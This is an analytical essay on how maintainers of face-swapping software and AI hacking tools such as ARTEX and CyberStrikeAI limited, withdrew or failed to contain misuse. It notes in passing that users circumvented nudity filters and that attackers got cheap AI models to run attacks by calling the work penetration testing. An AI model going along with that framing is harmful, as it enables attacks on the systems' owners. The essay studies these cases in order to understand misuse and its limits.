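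"Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," another leader said. Refusing support fits Freedom 0 because everyone can still run the program, and only the developers' help is limited. It is also harder to get around by forking than a filter is, since a fork doesn't come with the project's experienced members. Their help mattered at the time because users had to set up a software environment and do a fair amount of work by hand. Refusing support hinders abusers less as a program becomes easier to use.

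Widder and colleagues say that these efforts had clear effects, and report that users thought the developers were doing all they could. This is evidence about the community's opinion of itself, since the researchers didn't count abusive videos before and after the rules or follow the people the leaders banned. Not all members shared the official view. One participant thought it acceptable to make pornography of someone without their consent as long as nobody else saw it.

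The leaders' own conduct was also inconsistent. One leader sometimes learned from crash logs, the technical records the program could produce when it failed, that people were using the software for pornography. The leader tried not to read that part and admitted that someone could argue for banning such users at once, but kept using the logs because they helped improve the program.

This evidence is the hardest in the study to reconcile with the project's account of itself. The leaders said they could do little because they couldn't see what people did with the software, but here one of them could see it and chose to ignore it. A log wouldn't show whether the person in the video had consented, but a question in the chat server didn't show that either, and the rule there was to ban the user anyway. Using such a log to fix a bug also helps the person whose program crashed, so it is a kind of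 technical support.

The leaders were also trying to set standards for people they would never meet. Widder contrasts them with a NASA group developing a tool for writing space mission software. Everyone who built or used that tool agreed that a lost spacecraft would be a disaster. The face-swapping developers could agree on rules among themselves, but they shared no such understanding with the many strangers who downloaded their program.

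### Pressure from Google and GitHub

Outside pressure, as well as members' consciences, shaped the project's rules. News reports had linked the software with non-consensual pornography. Google removed the project from its search results, GitHub required visitors to log in to see the repository, and Discord banned some of the members. One leader said that the public statements were a response to this treatment. Another remembered a more spontaneous agreement, in which the leaders "just all happened to be in the same place". Different people may have had different reasons, so both accounts may be true.

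To get GitHub's login wall lifted, a leader worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old issue threads and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition. The leaders cared how easily new users and contributors could find the official version, and GitHub controlled that.

Maintainers also cared about their reputation. One project leader said that misuse of the software wouldn't feel especially bad, because it was expected, but that a notorious video with the project's name attached would be upsetting. Professional deepfake artists had more to lose, since clients might associate them with pornography. Some had started to call their work "synthetic media", and many were hostile to newcomers who wanted tips on making sexual content. This concern for reputation is selfish but can still protect victims, though it only restrains people who want to be respectable. Maintainers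 who look for users on a pornography site have little reason to share it.

Members resented the uneven treatment, saying that a competing project linked to a pornography site for technical support and had apparently faced no comparable restrictions. Widder and colleagues weren't sure that the project they studied had broken GitHub's rules, and they asked platforms to publish clear policies and enforce them consistently. GitHub proposed a policy two years later in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024). Some developers worried that it would go too far. In the public discussion on GitHub, one asked whether the policy would also ban Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, and the popular programs for running it.

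### What developers wrote in public

People may give an interviewer the answers they think will sound best. Records that developers leave in the course of their work avoid this problem. Rachel Winter and Anastasia Salter, whose 2020 study Widder and colleagues cite, analysed posts on Reddit and GitHub and found a tension between moderation and the open-source ethos. They concluded that deepfake developers had deliberately spread to places with little moderation, and that this let people keep making non-consensual pornography after Reddit and other sites had acted against it.

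Winter and Salter's account is much harsher than the one from the interviews, perhaps because the two studies covered different people. Winter and Salter followed a series of codebases and the communities around them, while Widder and colleagues chose a project for its unusual interest in ethics. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what willing maintainers can do than of what most deepfake developers were like.

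Newton and colleagues also found reasons for doubt in a case study of face-swapping repositories. They identified five themes: treating human subjects as abstractions, keeping a distance from pornography, presenting oneself selectively, community, and indifference to harm. They argued that the developers' focus on technical matters disguised a toxic masculine culture. The leader who treated crash logs, a record of possible abuse, as information about bugs fits part of this description. But developers also tailor their public posts, knowing that employers, journalists and hosting platforms can read them. Someone who never mentions victims on GitHub may still think about them.

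### Interviews with model creators in 2026

Most of the recent interview studies of AI developers cover topics other than how maintainers respond to abuse. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) is about how people document generative models, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) is about how open language-model projects organise their work, and *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is about the concerns of developers who build on other people's models.

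*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) is the closest successor to the deepfake interviews. It is based on interviews with 19 people in the United States who make and publish image-generation models. Seventeen were hobbyists, and two were freelancers who took commissions. They typically started from an existing open model, trained it further on pictures they chose, and shared the result on Civitai, Hugging Face or a Discord server. The researchers showed participants safety rules based on Civitai's and asked how they would apply them.

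Some of these creators felt the same loss of control as the face-swapping developers. They described their models as "out of control" after release, because they couldn't see what others did with them unless someone reported it. One found pornographic images that others had made with his model against his wishes. Another said that creators should avoid harmful training data and write clear documentation, but that users should answer for what they did afterwards. *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es blog post about open-weight models, divides responsibility similarly. It holds the model's developer responsible for training and release, whoever builds a product with the model for permissions and deployment, and the user for deliberate misuse.

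Twelve of the 19 wanted platforms to take decisive action against models that could cause serious harm, such as those that produce sexual images of children or realistic pictures of identifiable people. They thought strict moderation would keep the platforms safe and attract a wider range of users. They were more open to restrictions than the face-swapping developers had been, but supporting a platform's ban is easier than putting a limit in one's own software. Kang and colleagues also noticed in pilot interviews that people tended to give answers that made them look responsible, so they changed their questions to reduce this.

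The other seven also wanted to prevent explicit harm but had reservations about strict rules. They mainly doubted that they could honestly declare a model safe when it was built on other people's models and strangers could remix it again. One participant, who made models for football memes, thought a ban on depicting real people would be unfair to humour. Another said creators kept making sexually offensive models because audiences wanted them and "ethics are boring".

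Seventeen of the creators relied heavily on a community, usually a Discord server, and several took its rules more seriously than the platform's. Those rules mostly protected members from each other, and a group might expel someone for copying another member's model or failing to give credit. According to one participant, however, the community did not strictly enforce rules against models that could produce explicit harm unless the harm affected its own members. The face-swapping project, by contrast, used bans to protect people outside the group. A close community can evidently enforce rules without a licence or a filter, but it may have no interest in protecting outsiders.

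Six creators shared models only in private channels, with friends, colleagues and others they trusted. Their reasons included fear of being copied and unease about who might use their work on a public site. Sharing privately goes further than denying support, because a stranger can't fork a model that was never posted publicly, but any member of the group could still pass the file on.

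## Records of features refused, filtered or left out

The leaders whom Widder and colleagues interviewed decided against a nudity filter, partly because they expected someone to remove it. Developers of several other face-swapping programs added one. Their project pages, release notes and issue threads give their reasons and sometimes show what users did next. These programs also provide evidence on withheld capabilities, because many of them depend on one published model whose developers did not release better versions.

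### FaceFusion's nudity check

FaceFusion is an open-source program that swaps faces in pictures and videos. It analyses each file first and stops if it detects nudity, which some users mistook for a fault. In FaceFusion's *FAQ*, the developers explain why the program stops once the analysis reaches 100%: "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations." NSFW means "not safe for work" and mostly refers to nudity and pornography.

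Like the chat-server ban in the interview study, the filter also covers consensual pornography, but it lets through harmful fakes without nudity, such as a video of a relative asking for money.

The developers have kept the filter and updated its detection in version 3.2.0. Users have published ways to bypass filters of this kind, and one claimed to have bypassed the updated version while it was still the latest. That user hesitated to share the method and asked others whether it would be appropriate. The update only briefly delayed someone with that much skill. People without that skill had to wait for someone to publish a method, which depended partly on whether people like this user thought it was right to publish one.

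Some people who run copies of FaceFusion for others have left the filter in place. According to *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face thread opened by jbecart, visitors to one public copy had seen sexual images belonging to other visitors. The person running it replied that FaceFusion prohibits and blurs such material, and that they had installed the official program without changing its code. If the report was accurate, the filter had missed something or the site had leaked uploaded files. Visitors to such a site cannot remove the filter, although people who install the program themselves can. FaceFusion Mobile, an adaptation for phones, also includes a nudity-detection model.

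### ReActor's blocked repository

ReActor adds face-swapping to ComfyUI, a program in which users assemble the steps for generating an image. GitHub blocked ReActor's original repository, and the developer published a new one with a nudity detector. In the release notes, reproduced in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI*, the developer says they added the detector "to not violate GitHub rules". A general disclaimer on the same page promises preventative measures against unethical uses, but the first version had no nudity detector.

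InstaSD's *faceswap with the inswapper model* dates the block to late 2024. RunComfy's *ReActor Node for ComfyUI* lists an update to the original repository on 6 January 2025, so the block may have come slightly later. The original repository had about 1,780 stars (public bookmarks by GitHub users).

InstaSD, which runs image software on its own computers for customers, told them it had kept the original version, so they did not have to wait. In *Simple Guide to Face Swap in ComfyUI Using ReActor Node*, Amal attributes the removal to improper use and urges readers to behave responsibly. But Amal had trouble running the filtered version and preferred the original, which was still available from another code host.

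As Amal's preference illustrates, a filter that makes a program less reliable may lead people with no interest in sexual images to move to an unfiltered copy and recommend it to others. One of the leaders in the interview study feared this kind of migration, though one user's guide can't establish how common it was. Convenience also favored the version that GitHub allows, which is the one a beginner gets by typing ReActor's name into a search box to install it in ComfyUI.

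FaceFusion and ReActor have similar filters, but FaceFusion's developers cite ethics as the reason, while ReActor's developer cites the host's rules. A developer who adds a filter to satisfy a host may have little reason to make it stronger than the host requires. But the ReActor case suggests that a host can get a developer to add a filter to a popular tool that didn't have one.

### Deep-Live-Cam

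Deep-Live-Cam replaces a person's face in live video, using a single photograph of someone else. Its author had earlier published roop-cam, a fork of a project called nsfw-roop, and closed roop-cam to further changes on 22 May 2024. Both projects are named after roop, a program from which several face-swapping tools descend.

Deep-Live-Cam's developers state in a disclaimer, which still appears in a fork called Deep Live Cam, that a built-in check stops the program from processing nudity, graphic content and "sensitive material like war footage". They say they may shut down the project or add watermarks if the law requires it. Xataka On's *New Tool for Creating Deepfakes for Free Rekindles Debate on the Dangers* reported the same restrictions, attributing the claim to the creators.

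The program's dependency list gives some support to the claim. According to Ecosyste.ms, the list still included a nudity classifier in November 2026. It contains no separate classifier for war footage, so it is unclear how the program would recognise such footage. The list also does not show whether the nudity check runs by default.

On 17 November 2026, Deep-Live-Cam had 98,186 stars and 14,329 forks, about 14 times as many forks as the 2017 face-swapping repository. Only 255 people had sent Deep-Live-Cam a pull request, so most of the forks were evidently not used to contribute changes to the project. Many may be unused copies, and nobody has counted how many lack the nudity check.

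A nudity check also misses impersonation on calls, the abuse to which a live tool is best suited, because neither the fraudster nor the person being imitated is likely to be nude. A filter can't easily block this impersonation, because a swindler's impression of a politician may look the same to software as a comedian's.

### A request to stop development

A software engineer whose parents had been scammed posted *Stop developing this technology* (2022) on the issue page of a live face-swapping program that uses models from DeepFaceLab. The engineer asked the developers to stop and to think of ways to recognise harmful uses.

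People argued in the thread for more than a year, and most rejected the request. They compared the program to cars, guns, telephones and gift cards, which criminals also use. An early reply advised the engineer to learn to recognise fakes. Someone else objected that this puts the burden on children, the elderly and people too tired to stay alert. Another participant pointed out that a bank manager might also be fooled, so even a person who could spot every fake would still be at risk.

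Some replies described benefits. A commenter with a background in health care suggested that people who cannot speak could join video chats through a speaking likeness of themselves, and that patients could practise speech with an avatar. Others argued that realistic fakes help researchers train software to detect them. The engineer's supporters answered that better detection didn't require publishing tools for fraud and revenge pornography.

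One participant asked for a licence that would forbid using the software against people. Another doubted that the discussion would persuade any contributor to stop and advised the critics to write to their legislators. A year after the original post, someone complained that the project still listed MrDeepFakes, a pornography site, as one of its top communities. The project could have removed that link without affecting the medical or artistic uses. Nobody in the thread agreed to stop work, and most participants ignored the engineer's smaller request about recognising harmful uses.

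### The model that InsightFace released

FaceFusion, ReActor and other programs rely on inswapper_128, a model published by the face-analysis project InsightFace. Earlier programs had to train on many pictures of a person before they could insert that person's face. Inswapper_128 needs only one picture, according to InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025).

A program that uses the model first finds and aligns the faces in the source and target pictures. It converts the source face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the person's features but leaves out lighting and expression. The model then redraws the target face with the source's identity, keeping the target's expression, lighting and pose. The program blends the new face into the target picture. InsightFace credits the model with inspiring roop, ReActor and FaceFusion.

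FaceFusion's users wanted a sharper version of the model, whose 128-by-128-pixel output looks blurred in a large picture. The developers replied that InsightFace had decided, for ethical reasons, not to release its higher-resolution models.

InsightFace also has a commercial interest in restricting access to its models. Its *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* offers two better models, Dax and Evi, only through a commercial programming interface. The organisation reviews each customer's intended use and promises not to authorise harmful or illegal uses. The Big Laskowski, a developer who built a program on the model, gives another reason in *Faceoff*, saying that spammers flooded in after the GitHub release and InsightFace moved its more advanced version to Discord.

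These explanations are compatible, since withholding the models could reduce abuse, keep spammers away and bring in money. But InsightFace is a poor example of restraint by volunteers, because a company that earns money from a closed model has a reason to keep it closed even if it isn't worried about misuse.

InsightFace has also put higher-resolution face-swapping into consumer apps, so the public can use it even though InsightFace has kept the model from other developers. deepinsight's *inswapper-512-live* (2025) announced a phone app in August 2025 and a Mac app in November, both using a model with 512 in its name. The apps process video on the user's own device, so InsightFace can see less of what people do with them than it could if the video passed through its servers.

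### Copies of the old model

InsightFace also tried to restrict inswapper_128 after many people had downloaded it. In one version of its project page, InsightFace announced it had "temporarily removed" its example code and sent visitors to a demonstration on Discord. By August 2024, it had stopped maintaining the model and was directing people to its commercial product, Picsi.Ai. Both versions of the page still had instructions for downloading the model, although The Big Laskowski reports that InsightFace had removed the file from GitHub.

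The model's author also asked Hugging Face to take down a copy that someone else had uploaded. According to Hugging Face's *Access to this model has been disabled*, the platform agreed, noting that the original repository did not specify a licence for redistributing the model.

Other copies stayed up, including one that thebiglaskowski posted as *inswapper_128.onnx*. A 2024 snapshot listed 35 apps on Hugging Face that used it, including one with "nsfw-face-swap" in its name. smegmarip published another copy in *Upload insightface/inswapper_128.onnx with huggingface_hub*. Its checksum, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, matches the one on ReActor's project page, so the two files are identical. The model is only about 554 megabytes, which makes it easy to copy.

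Licensing had more effect on businesses. RunDiffusion, which rents out computers for image generation, stopped supplying the model because of restrictions on commercial use. Its customers can still use it if they find and upload it themselves, which is harder for beginners but makes very little difference to anyone who already has the file.

InsightFace no longer hides its old model, inswapper_128. It now calls the model "the de facto standard for open-source face swapping", publishes sample code for it and sells commercial licences.

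### Substitutes for the withheld models

The higher-resolution models were harder to replace because InsightFace had never published the files. In *innswap*, a note accompanying another copy of the old model, Dullson regretted having no access to the newer version, which was available only through a Discord bot.

Developers first found ways to improve results from the old face-swapping model without needing a new one. FaceFusion's developers added an option called pixel boost to get around the model's low resolution, while The Big Laskowski used separate programs to sharpen the results.

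On 28 October 2024, a developer started ReSwapper, a project to reproduce InsightFace's model. RepositoryStats' *somanchiu / ReSwapper* records that the project includes a trained model and the training code, which would let others try to improve the model. Four months later, the project had 141 stars and 17 forks. ReActor's developer added support for ReSwapper and welcomed it as a step towards an alternative, but wrote that InsightFace's model still produced the best likeness.

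Around June 2025, FaceFusion's developers uploaded HyperSwap, their own set of face-swapping models, to FaceFusion's *models-3.3.0*. Its output is 256 by 256 pixels, which is four times as many pixels as the old model produces. ReActor's developer then added support for HyperSwap (*github Gourieff/ComfyUI-ReActor v0.6.2*).

Programs were already using inswapper_128 in 2023, so an openly published model with higher resolution took roughly two years to become available. This fits the prediction that withholding a scarce component delays others for longer than adding a filter does, but it is weak evidence for the size of the delay. Pixel boost and sharpening programs may have made a new model less urgent, and somebody might have taken just as long to publish one if InsightFace had never made a better model. These records also don't show that fewer people made abusive images in the meantime.

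FaceFusion's developers, who block nudity for ethical reasons, ended this scarcity by releasing HyperSwap. HyperSwap is a set of separate files, so other programs can load it without FaceFusion's filter, which the developers may have thought was enough to prevent abuse. ReActor has its own filter, but another program might not. A developer who limits one program can therefore weaken another developer's restraint by publishing a component for the first.

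### Limits in image generation

Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that replaces a suspect picture with a black one. Programs built on Stable Diffusion can turn it off, so their developers largely decide whether users encounter the filter.

AI Horde, a service that sends image requests to volunteers' computers, has banned sexual images of children from the start, without exceptions, according to dbzer0's *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*. The service's creator wasn't sure whether generating such images for personal use was illegal and chose to be cautious.

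Enforcing the ban took weeks of work. The creator gave volunteers lists of forbidden terms that they could adjust, and blocked people who used VPNs, which hide a user's internet address. A text filter checked every request, and the creator later added an AI-based filter. Users evidently kept trying to get past the limits, since one rule and one filter were not enough.

AI Horde can refuse people much as a server rental company can. Someone it turns away needs a suitable computer to run Stable Diffusion at home, and copying the service's code would not give them access to the volunteers' computers.

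### Refusals that leave little trace

These cases are a biased sample of maintainers' decisions. A blocked project with thousands of users attracts attention, especially if it returns. A maintainer who turns down a harmful feature in a small project may leave only a closed issue, and one who privately decides never to build the feature leaves no record.

Suppose, as an invented example, that maintainers refuse 100 features and popular forks later supply 20 of them. If observers notice 90% of those reversals but only 5% of the 80 refusals that last, they will know of 18 failures and 4 successes. Refusal will appear to fail 82% of the time, although its true failure rate is 20%. Refusal will look less effective than it is whenever reversals get much more publicity than refusals that last.

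Public issue trackers should contain some of the missing refusals, but these refusals are hard to identify. For example, Ecosyste.ms' *gourieff/comfyui-reactor issues and pull requests* lists a closed proposal for ReActor titled "README.md" with the label "rejected", but gives no reason. The proposal may have been abusive, careless or unnecessary.

The Deep-Live-Cam repository poses the same problem on a larger scale. Its developers had merged 106 of 394 pull requests by November 2026. The other 288 include proposals that contained mistakes, became outdated or were still waiting for a decision, so they can't be counted as ethical refusals. Ecosyste.ms lists only two labels for them, "dependencies" and "python". A researcher would have to read each proposal to find any that asked for a misuse-prone feature, and might still not learn why a maintainer had declined it.

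The record also leaves out failures, such as filters that people remove privately and embarrassing discussions that maintainers delete. These gaps make refusals look more effective than they are. Publicity about hostile forks has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A fairer study would select requests before knowing what happened to them, then follow each for the same length of time. It would record whether anyone supplied the missing feature, how well the substitute worked and how many people used it. Without that information, a study would count a fork that appears in a day but has no users as the same kind of failure as a fork that replaces the original project.

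### Comparison of the cases

| Case and date | Request or pressure | Answer | Stated reason | What outsiders did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceFusion's filter, updated in version 3.2.0 | Users asked why the program stopped | Kept the nudity filter and updated it | Ethics | One user claimed to have got past the update; one public site left the filter in place | Before the next release |
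| ReActor, around the end of 2024 | GitHub blocked the repository | Published a version with a nudity detector | GitHub's rules | One firm kept the original version, and another code host still carried it | No wait for the firm's customers |
| Deep-Live-Cam, nudity classifier still listed in November 2026 | Concern about unethical uses | Described a built-in check and possible closure or watermarks | Law and ethics | Created 14,329 forks; the number without the check is unknown | Unknown |
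| Live face-swapping program, February 2022 | A scam victim's relative asked the developers to stop | Nobody in the thread agreed | Users, not tools, are to blame | Argued over the request, mostly against it | More than a year of discussion |
| InsightFace's old model, restricted by August 2024 | Spam, according to one developer | Stopped maintaining it and asked for a copy to be removed | No redistribution licence, in Hugging Face's notice | Uploaded identical copies | Copies already in use in 2024 |
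| InsightFace's better models, withheld from about 2023 | Users wanted higher resolution | Kept the models closed and sold access | Ethics, according to FaceFusion | Built ReSwapper and HyperSwap | Roughly two years to an open 256-pixel model |
| AI Horde, from its launch | Users tried to make sexual images of children | Banned them and added several filters | Caution about the law | Kept trying to get past the limits | Repeated attempts over the life of the service |

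## Records of tools withdrawn after abuse

The maintainers of FaceFusion and ReActor kept their projects going and added limits to them. Other maintainers have stopped work on a tool, closed it or removed it from public view, giving up any influence they had from running the official version. The aftermath of withdrawal is most fully documented for ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, two AI hacking tools that their owners withdrew in the autumn of 2026.

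### Roop's last notice

The maintainer of Roop, the face-swapping program from which several others descend, stopped working on it in 2023. A copy of *Roop* on the Chinese code host GitLink preserves the maintainer's explanation of no longer having "the interest or time to oversee the development" of the software. The maintainer thanked the contributors and told users that the program still worked but would receive no more updates.

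This may not have been a response to abuse. In a disclaimer on the same page, the developers acknowledged "potential ethical issues" and mentioned measures against nudity, but the author did not give misuse as a reason for leaving. Overseeing a face-swapping project could well include dealing with people who want it for pornography, but it also includes fixing bugs and reading other people's code, which alone can wear out a developer.

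Roop's author left the code up, so nobody had to recover it. The developers of its successors set their own limits. Deep-Live-Cam's developers included a nudity check, while the name nsfw-roop suggests that its developer wanted a version of roop without one. Roop's author had left the project and had no say in either decision.

### ARTEX's ten weeks on GitHub

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are meant for penetration testing, in which specialists look for weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Both use AI models to plan and carry out much of the work with little human supervision.

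A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026 under the AGPL-3.0, an open-source licence, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Autumn-27 was already known for ScopeSentry, a program that maps an organisation's systems and has more than 2,000 stars. ARTEX gained an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars within ten weeks.

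Criminals noticed ARTEX almost immediately. By mid-August, one group using it had left its working files exposed on the internet, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike described that group's attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The attackers had taken personal information on about 67,000 people.

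Autumn-27 responded the next day with a statement on GitHub. The developer denied any connection with the attacks and said that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes the developer as calling malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer ended the statement by announcing that ARTEX would receive no more updates and would become closed source.

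The reaction to the published report was about as fast as could be expected, but the report came late, after ARTEX had been public for 74 days. A developer can't see attacks made with a downloadable program and usually has to wait until an outsider investigates.

The repository became unreachable around 8 or 9 October. GitHub shows the same "not found" page for deleted and private repositories, so outsiders can't tell whether this one was deleted or made private. The statement is also ambiguous, as YAC News points out, because "closed source" suggests that the author kept the code for private use, while "no longer updated" suggests that work on it had ended. Public forks stay online in either case, and the licence still lets people share them.

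### The copies that remained

Five weeks later, on 13 November, the FBI warned companies and public bodies in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that ARTEX was still spreading through forks, localised versions, archived copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. Google's researchers also mentioned the paid edition. Neither organisation named its seller, so it is unclear whether ARTEX PRO is connected to Autumn-27.

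On 5 December, more than eight weeks after the withdrawal, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) reported that recent attacks had used ARTEX.

Autumn-27 had stopped updating ARTEX, but some of the people who kept copies developed them further. According to YAC News, one fork's maintainer describes it as a continuously maintained open-source version of Autumn-27's code, and another fork is an English translation. The translation may make ARTEX easier to use for people who can't read Chinese.

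The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 compiled, ready-to-run samples of the program and grouped them into 11 families of forks built on the same core. Some had new names, and others were disguised with innocuous page titles. People who disguise copies this way probably expect trouble from defenders or hosting platforms, and searching only for the name "ARTEX" will miss these copies.

Eleven is probably an undercount, because ReversingLabs could sort only the samples it had. It is also a count of versions, not users, so one family might have thousands of users and another only its author. The withdrawal did not necessarily cause these forks. Developers could fork ARTEX from the day of its release, and some would probably have done so even if Autumn-27 had carried on.

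The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported on 6 November that a ready-made package of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software packages, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running the package. YAC News reports that people had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and that 62 ARTEX installations visible from the internet were running the altered version in early November.

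Several things could explain the large gap between 9,000 and 62. One person can download a package many times, automated systems download packages that nobody uses, and most installations may not be visible from outside. The Cloud Security Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. It is unclear how far the withdrawal was to blame, since somebody could have put a tampered package on Docker Hub while the official repository was still open. But the withdrawal did remove the obvious place to get a clean copy.

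### Requests to the redistributors

After Autumn-27 had gone, anyone who wanted ARTEX off GitHub had to ask the people who were still sharing it. In November, Cox asked several of them what they thought of such requests. One reply became the title of a newsletter, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026). The apparent reason is that the code is "already copied everywhere", in the words of the headline of Cox's main article.

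Widder and colleagues heard this inevitability argument from developers of face-swapping software. Each redistributor is right that other copies are available, but the others keep those copies up for the same reason.

The redistributors also have less excuse than the original author. Autumn-27 published ARTEX before any known attacks used it, and may have expected security professionals to be its main users. By 23 November, when Cox's articles appeared, the FBI had publicly described the attacks. Anyone still sharing the code could no longer claim not to know about them, although some may have believed that defenders needed it too.

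In July, one developer could have kept ARTEX private, but by November, removing it from public view required the consent of every redistributor. If each of the 11 fork families had one maintainer, and each maintainer had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a removal request, the chance that all 11 would agree would be about 9%. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to removal, since a single refusal keeps the tool public. A hosting platform can remove copies without their maintainers' consent, but only on its own site.

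### CyberStrikeAI's new owner

CyberStrikeAI followed a similar course, but a company made the decision. The tool began as an open-source project by a developer in China. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the security company Team Cymru, assessed that the developer had some ties to the Chinese government. According to the project's page, people were to use the tool only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test.

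That notice had no visible effect on attackers. CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026) reports that by early March 2026, researchers had linked CyberStrikeAI to a group that broke into hundreds of Fortinet firewalls, devices that protect company networks. The Chinese security company ThreatBook still bought the tool in late September. In November, Kaspersky, another security company, described a campaign that used it against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America.

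ThreatBook announced on 26 November that it was discontinuing the open-source version immediately and had permanently removed it from GitHub. It explained that attackers were increasingly using AI tools of this kind, including CyberStrikeAI. A closed edition with more advanced features, available only to "verified enterprises", would replace the open one.

With the closed edition, ThreatBook can check who a customer is before handing over the software and can refuse to sell, which Autumn-27 never could. The closed edition also gives ThreatBook a product to sell, so its motives are as hard to separate as InsightFace's. The timing isn't decisive either. Reports of abuse were more than six months old when ThreatBook bought the project, but attacks with such tools, and the attention they received, grew a great deal over the next two months.

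The open-source version of CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Independent forks were still available four days after ThreatBook's announcement, and an attacker needs only one that works. Many of the 1,300 were probably idle copies, as with other popular projects, and four days is too short to tell which ones anyone will maintain.

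ThreatBook told users to question the safety of forks. This was sound advice after the tampered ARTEX package, though a company selling the official product would be expected to give it anyway. It leaves independent researchers, students and small organisations that used the open version legitimately in the most awkward position, because they may not qualify as verified enterprises. To carry on, they must trust a stranger's fork or switch to another tool.

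### What withdrawal changed

The most certain effect of withdrawal is that official updates end. Most software gradually becomes less useful without updates, but ARTEX may age more slowly because it has no AI model of its own. Users connect it to an outside supplier's model, so an abandoned copy can become more capable when someone connects it to a better one.

The same design lets suppliers close an attacker's account whether or not ARTEX is still on GitHub. But according to the FBI's alert of 13 November, the attackers it studied mostly chose inexpensive Chinese models that had no visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. Closing accounts at the stricter companies would therefore have affected only a minority of these attackers.

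In December, two security teams demonstrated that a system under attack by ARTEX could run its own code inside the part of the tool that holds passwords and other credentials, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). Because there is no official version to repair, each fork's maintainer has to fix the flaw separately, and some won't. Attackers who use an unfixed copy could lose control of their own equipment to an intended victim, and legitimate testers who use one run the same risk.

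Withdrawal also made it harder to know which copy to trust. People who can read code may inspect a fork and compile it themselves, while others are more likely to download a ready-made package, like the one with the backdoor. Distrust should therefore deter unskilled users more than skilled ones, in line with the earlier prediction about opportunists. But it deters only people who know about the danger, and the 9,000 downloads suggest that many users either didn't know or didn't care.

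Skilled attackers depended less on ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that had abused the tool, including Salt Typhoon, and says that it sped up work they were already doing. These groups could continue without it, though more slowly. The FBI was also concerned about people with minimal expertise, who could now run complicated attacks on several targets at once. If the withdrawal prevented any attacks, they were probably ones that these less skilled people would have made.

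The tool's official page had disappeared, along with the instructions and the author's name, which had served as a mark of quality. Someone following an old link in October would have reached an error page, and some casual visitors presumably gave up there. Others could quickly find copies on GitHub itself. Trendshift, a site that tracks popular GitHub projects, listed two of them.

People could also switch to a different program. The Hacker News reports that Italian and Swiss authorities had warned about attacks with three similar tools besides ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. Many operators already had another tool running. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, found at least 70 computers running both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, and others running ARTEX with different AI hacking tools.

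### Counting what was left

None of this shows whether Autumn-27 reduced attacks by taking ARTEX offline. Several organisations have published figures that seem relevant, but they counted different things.

| Count | Reported by | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,465 exposed computers, or about 815 separate installations | TechRadar | ARTEX, early November | How many there were before 8 October |
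| Over 1,600 exposed consoles | FBI | ARTEX, early November | How many more were hidden from view |
| 184 samples in 11 families | YAC News | Compiled copies of ARTEX | How many people used each family |
| About 9,000 downloads | YAC News | One tampered package | How many downloads led to use |
| Over 1,300 forks | The Hacker News | CyberStrikeAI on GitHub before removal | How many were active |

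The best-documented figure comes from Censys. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* on 5 November that the company had detected 1,465 computers with an ARTEX console, or control page, exposed to the internet. About 650 of these belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, leaving around 815 separate installations. Using the lower figure reduces the apparent size of the problem by almost half, but neither figure shows what the installations were for.

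Many of the operators may have been harmless. Censys stressed that not all of them were malicious, and its scan could have picked up a security firm testing a client's network. Only 155 of the computers were also running a tool common in cyberattacks. Even that doesn't prove bad intent, since some of those tools, such as Cobalt Strike, began as legitimate testing tools.

The count also misses careful operators who keep their ARTEX consoles off the public internet, so the scan finds mainly people who set the console up badly or didn't mind being seen. The number could fall without any drop in attacks if attackers read about the scan and hid their consoles. It could also rise faster than the harm done if many beginners started using the tool.

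The number of installations is a poor measure of damage, because attackers can leave one idle and use another against hundreds of organisations. In the campaign against customers of ConnectWise, a cloud backup provider, the attackers made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to TechRadar.

The attack figures are also uncertain. One version of the FBI's alert states that the ConnectWise break-in gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The version published as Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) on 19 November uses the same number for attempted sign-ins, as does YAC News. Attempts may fail, so the number of customers harmed could be far lower than 2,250.

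### Before and after 8 October

Researchers identified 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles by their internet addresses, and 7,596 of these first appeared after the repository was withdrawn, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The other 831 appeared during the ten and a half weeks when ARTEX was openly available. If the count ran until early December, the number of new addresses rose from about 80 a week before the withdrawal to about 950 a week after it.

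Withdrawal therefore did not end new installations. The figures can't establish that it had no effect or even increased installations, because they show what happened after 8 October but not what would have happened without the withdrawal, and a new tool that is catching on can grow very quickly by itself.

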